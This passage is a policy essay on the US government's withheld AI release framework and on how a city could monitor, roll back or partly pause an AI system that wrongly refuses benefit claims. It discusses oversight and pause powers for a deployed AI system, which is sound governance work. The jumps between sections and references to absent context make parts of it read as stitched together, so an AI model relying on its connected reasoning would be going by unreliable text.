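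*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing, who confirmed that the unpublished framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", although both terms reportedly help determine which models it covers. Open-weight models appear to be outside it. The smaller companies that make them worry that customers will prefer government-approved models, and they can't prepare for rules they haven't seen.

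In September more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to release its AI framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. The signatories ranged from the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They argued that secrecy would erode public trust and could entrench the most powerful AI companies. They also argued that Congress should be kept informed.

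Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had already requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and that it sued to enforce its request. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records include the seven-page framework itself, and that the government said it couldn't release even parts of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

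Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. The June order provides for classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. If the government published those tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and hostile states would learn which attacks most worry the government. Companies that hand over unreleased models also need to know that the government will protect those models. These reasons apply to the tests and the models, but not obviously to the definition of a covered model or the list of "trusted partners" who get early access.

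The city should likewise keep the monitor's invented claims secret and publish the standard that the system has to meet. The contract might define a serious fault as more than 50 wrongful refusals a month. Everyone could then see whether a finding should have led to action, even if they couldn't see all the evidence.

### Remedies for a live system

On a building site, the city can withhold payment until the builder replaces bad concrete. But an AI system may make thousands more decisions while the city and the vendor argue about earlier ones, so the remedy has to deal with past decisions as well as future ones.

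A fine on the vendor doesn't directly repay claimants or give the city a reason to act. Suppose the vendor charges €20,000 a month, and its system wrongly stops the claims of 100 people whose benefits average €600 a month. They lose €60,000 in the first month. If the city fines the vendor a tenth of its monthly fee, it collects €2,000 and keeps the €60,000 in unpaid benefits, so it is €62,000 better off while the claimants still have nothing. The fine may encourage more careful testing, but the city also needs a reason to act, such as a duty to repay claimants with interest.

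Reversing the decisions helps the people who lost money. If the fault began with an update on 3 May and the monitor proves it three months later, the system will have stopped about 1,500 claims, 300 of them wrongly. At 15 minutes a file, rechecking them all takes 375 hours, or two and a half months for one caseworker. The city can help most people sooner by starting with the files most likely to be wrong. If 500 of the files come from people with irregular wages and include 240 of the 300 mistakes, the caseworker will find four-fifths of the mistakes in the first 125 hours. The city should reopen the files without waiting for appeals. The monitor's speed also matters, because late payment won't undo an eviction.

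Going back to an earlier version prevents new mistakes only if an update caused the fault and the old version still exists, and the model provider may have retired it. The old version may also have faults of its own, so the monitor should first run its stored claims through both. If the new version wrongly stops 100 claims a month and the old one 40, going back is worthwhile but still leaves 40 errors a month to fix.

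The remaining option is to pause the system, which could do more harm than the fault. Suppose the system approves 9,500 of its 10,000 monthly claims, all correctly, and wrongly refuses another 100. Switching it off for a week, with nothing in its place, would delay about 2,240 valid claims to spare 23 people a wrongful refusal. A week's delay is less serious than a refusal that nobody corrects, but some of those 2,240 people will need the money for rent.

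Instead of stopping everything, the city can let the system keep approving claims and have caseworkers review the ones the system would stop. There are 500 of these a month, which at 15 minutes each is 125 hours, less than one full-time job. The caseworkers shouldn't see the system's score, or they may simply agree with it.

This partial pause takes little work only because the system stops few claims and the fault lies in its refusals. If the system were paying people who weren't entitled to the money, caseworkers might have to read all 10,000 files, and that would take about 17 people. Wrong payments are less urgent for claimants than wrong refusals, although a demand for repayment a year later can also do great harm.

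### Who should be able to pause it

There is a little evidence on monitors that can delay a project. During the refurbishment of the Hungarian nursery, the council emailed documents to the monitor before making decisions and gave it two days to respond. The building contractor told Beke and colleagues that needing the monitor's approval had caused minor delays, but that the monitor's technical expertise outweighed them. This is encouraging, but it is one contractor's opinion of a €1.3 million project, and a two-day wait is usually harder for a family that needs its benefits than for a builder.

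Giving the monitor the power to halt the whole system would be unwise. A vendor would have far more reason to befriend a monitor that could shut down its product. The monitor would also share the blame for every late payment, and Beke and colleagues found that monitors already feel responsible for delays they didn't cause. The monitor might therefore hesitate to halt the system when a halt was most needed.

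A power to start the partial pause is much easier to justify. If a caseworker costs €40 an hour, sending refusals to staff for a month costs the city €5,000. If the monitor is right about the fault, claimants keep €60,000 they would otherwise lose. On these figures, the pause is worth its cost if the monitor is right more than one time in twelve. The contract could limit the pause to 30 days and require the monitor to publish its reasons on the first day.

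A public authority should decide on anything more drastic. The monitor could have the right to trigger a review by the national audit office or the data protection authority, which would have to answer publicly within, say, 14 days. Such an authority can have power over the city, and the backing of one seems to have made Proética's letters to Peruvian mayors effective. An authority can also weigh the interests of everyone who depends on the payments.

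But a review is slower, and at the usual rate the system would wrongly stop about 47 more claims during those 14 days. That is a reason to start the partial pause first and let the authority decide whether to extend it. If the authority misses its deadline, the pause should continue until it decides.

The authority may not be independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a supposedly independent division of the US Commerce Department, were informally reporting to a White House office at its request. A city's monitor would do better to report to an audit office that answers to parliament than to an agency that answers to ministers, especially if the ministers want the software to succeed.

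The city's contract can't require a national authority to do any of this. The authority would have to agree in advance, or parliament would have to pass a law. Without either, the monitor can still start the partial pause and publish what it found, but after 30 days the city could send refusals back to the software.
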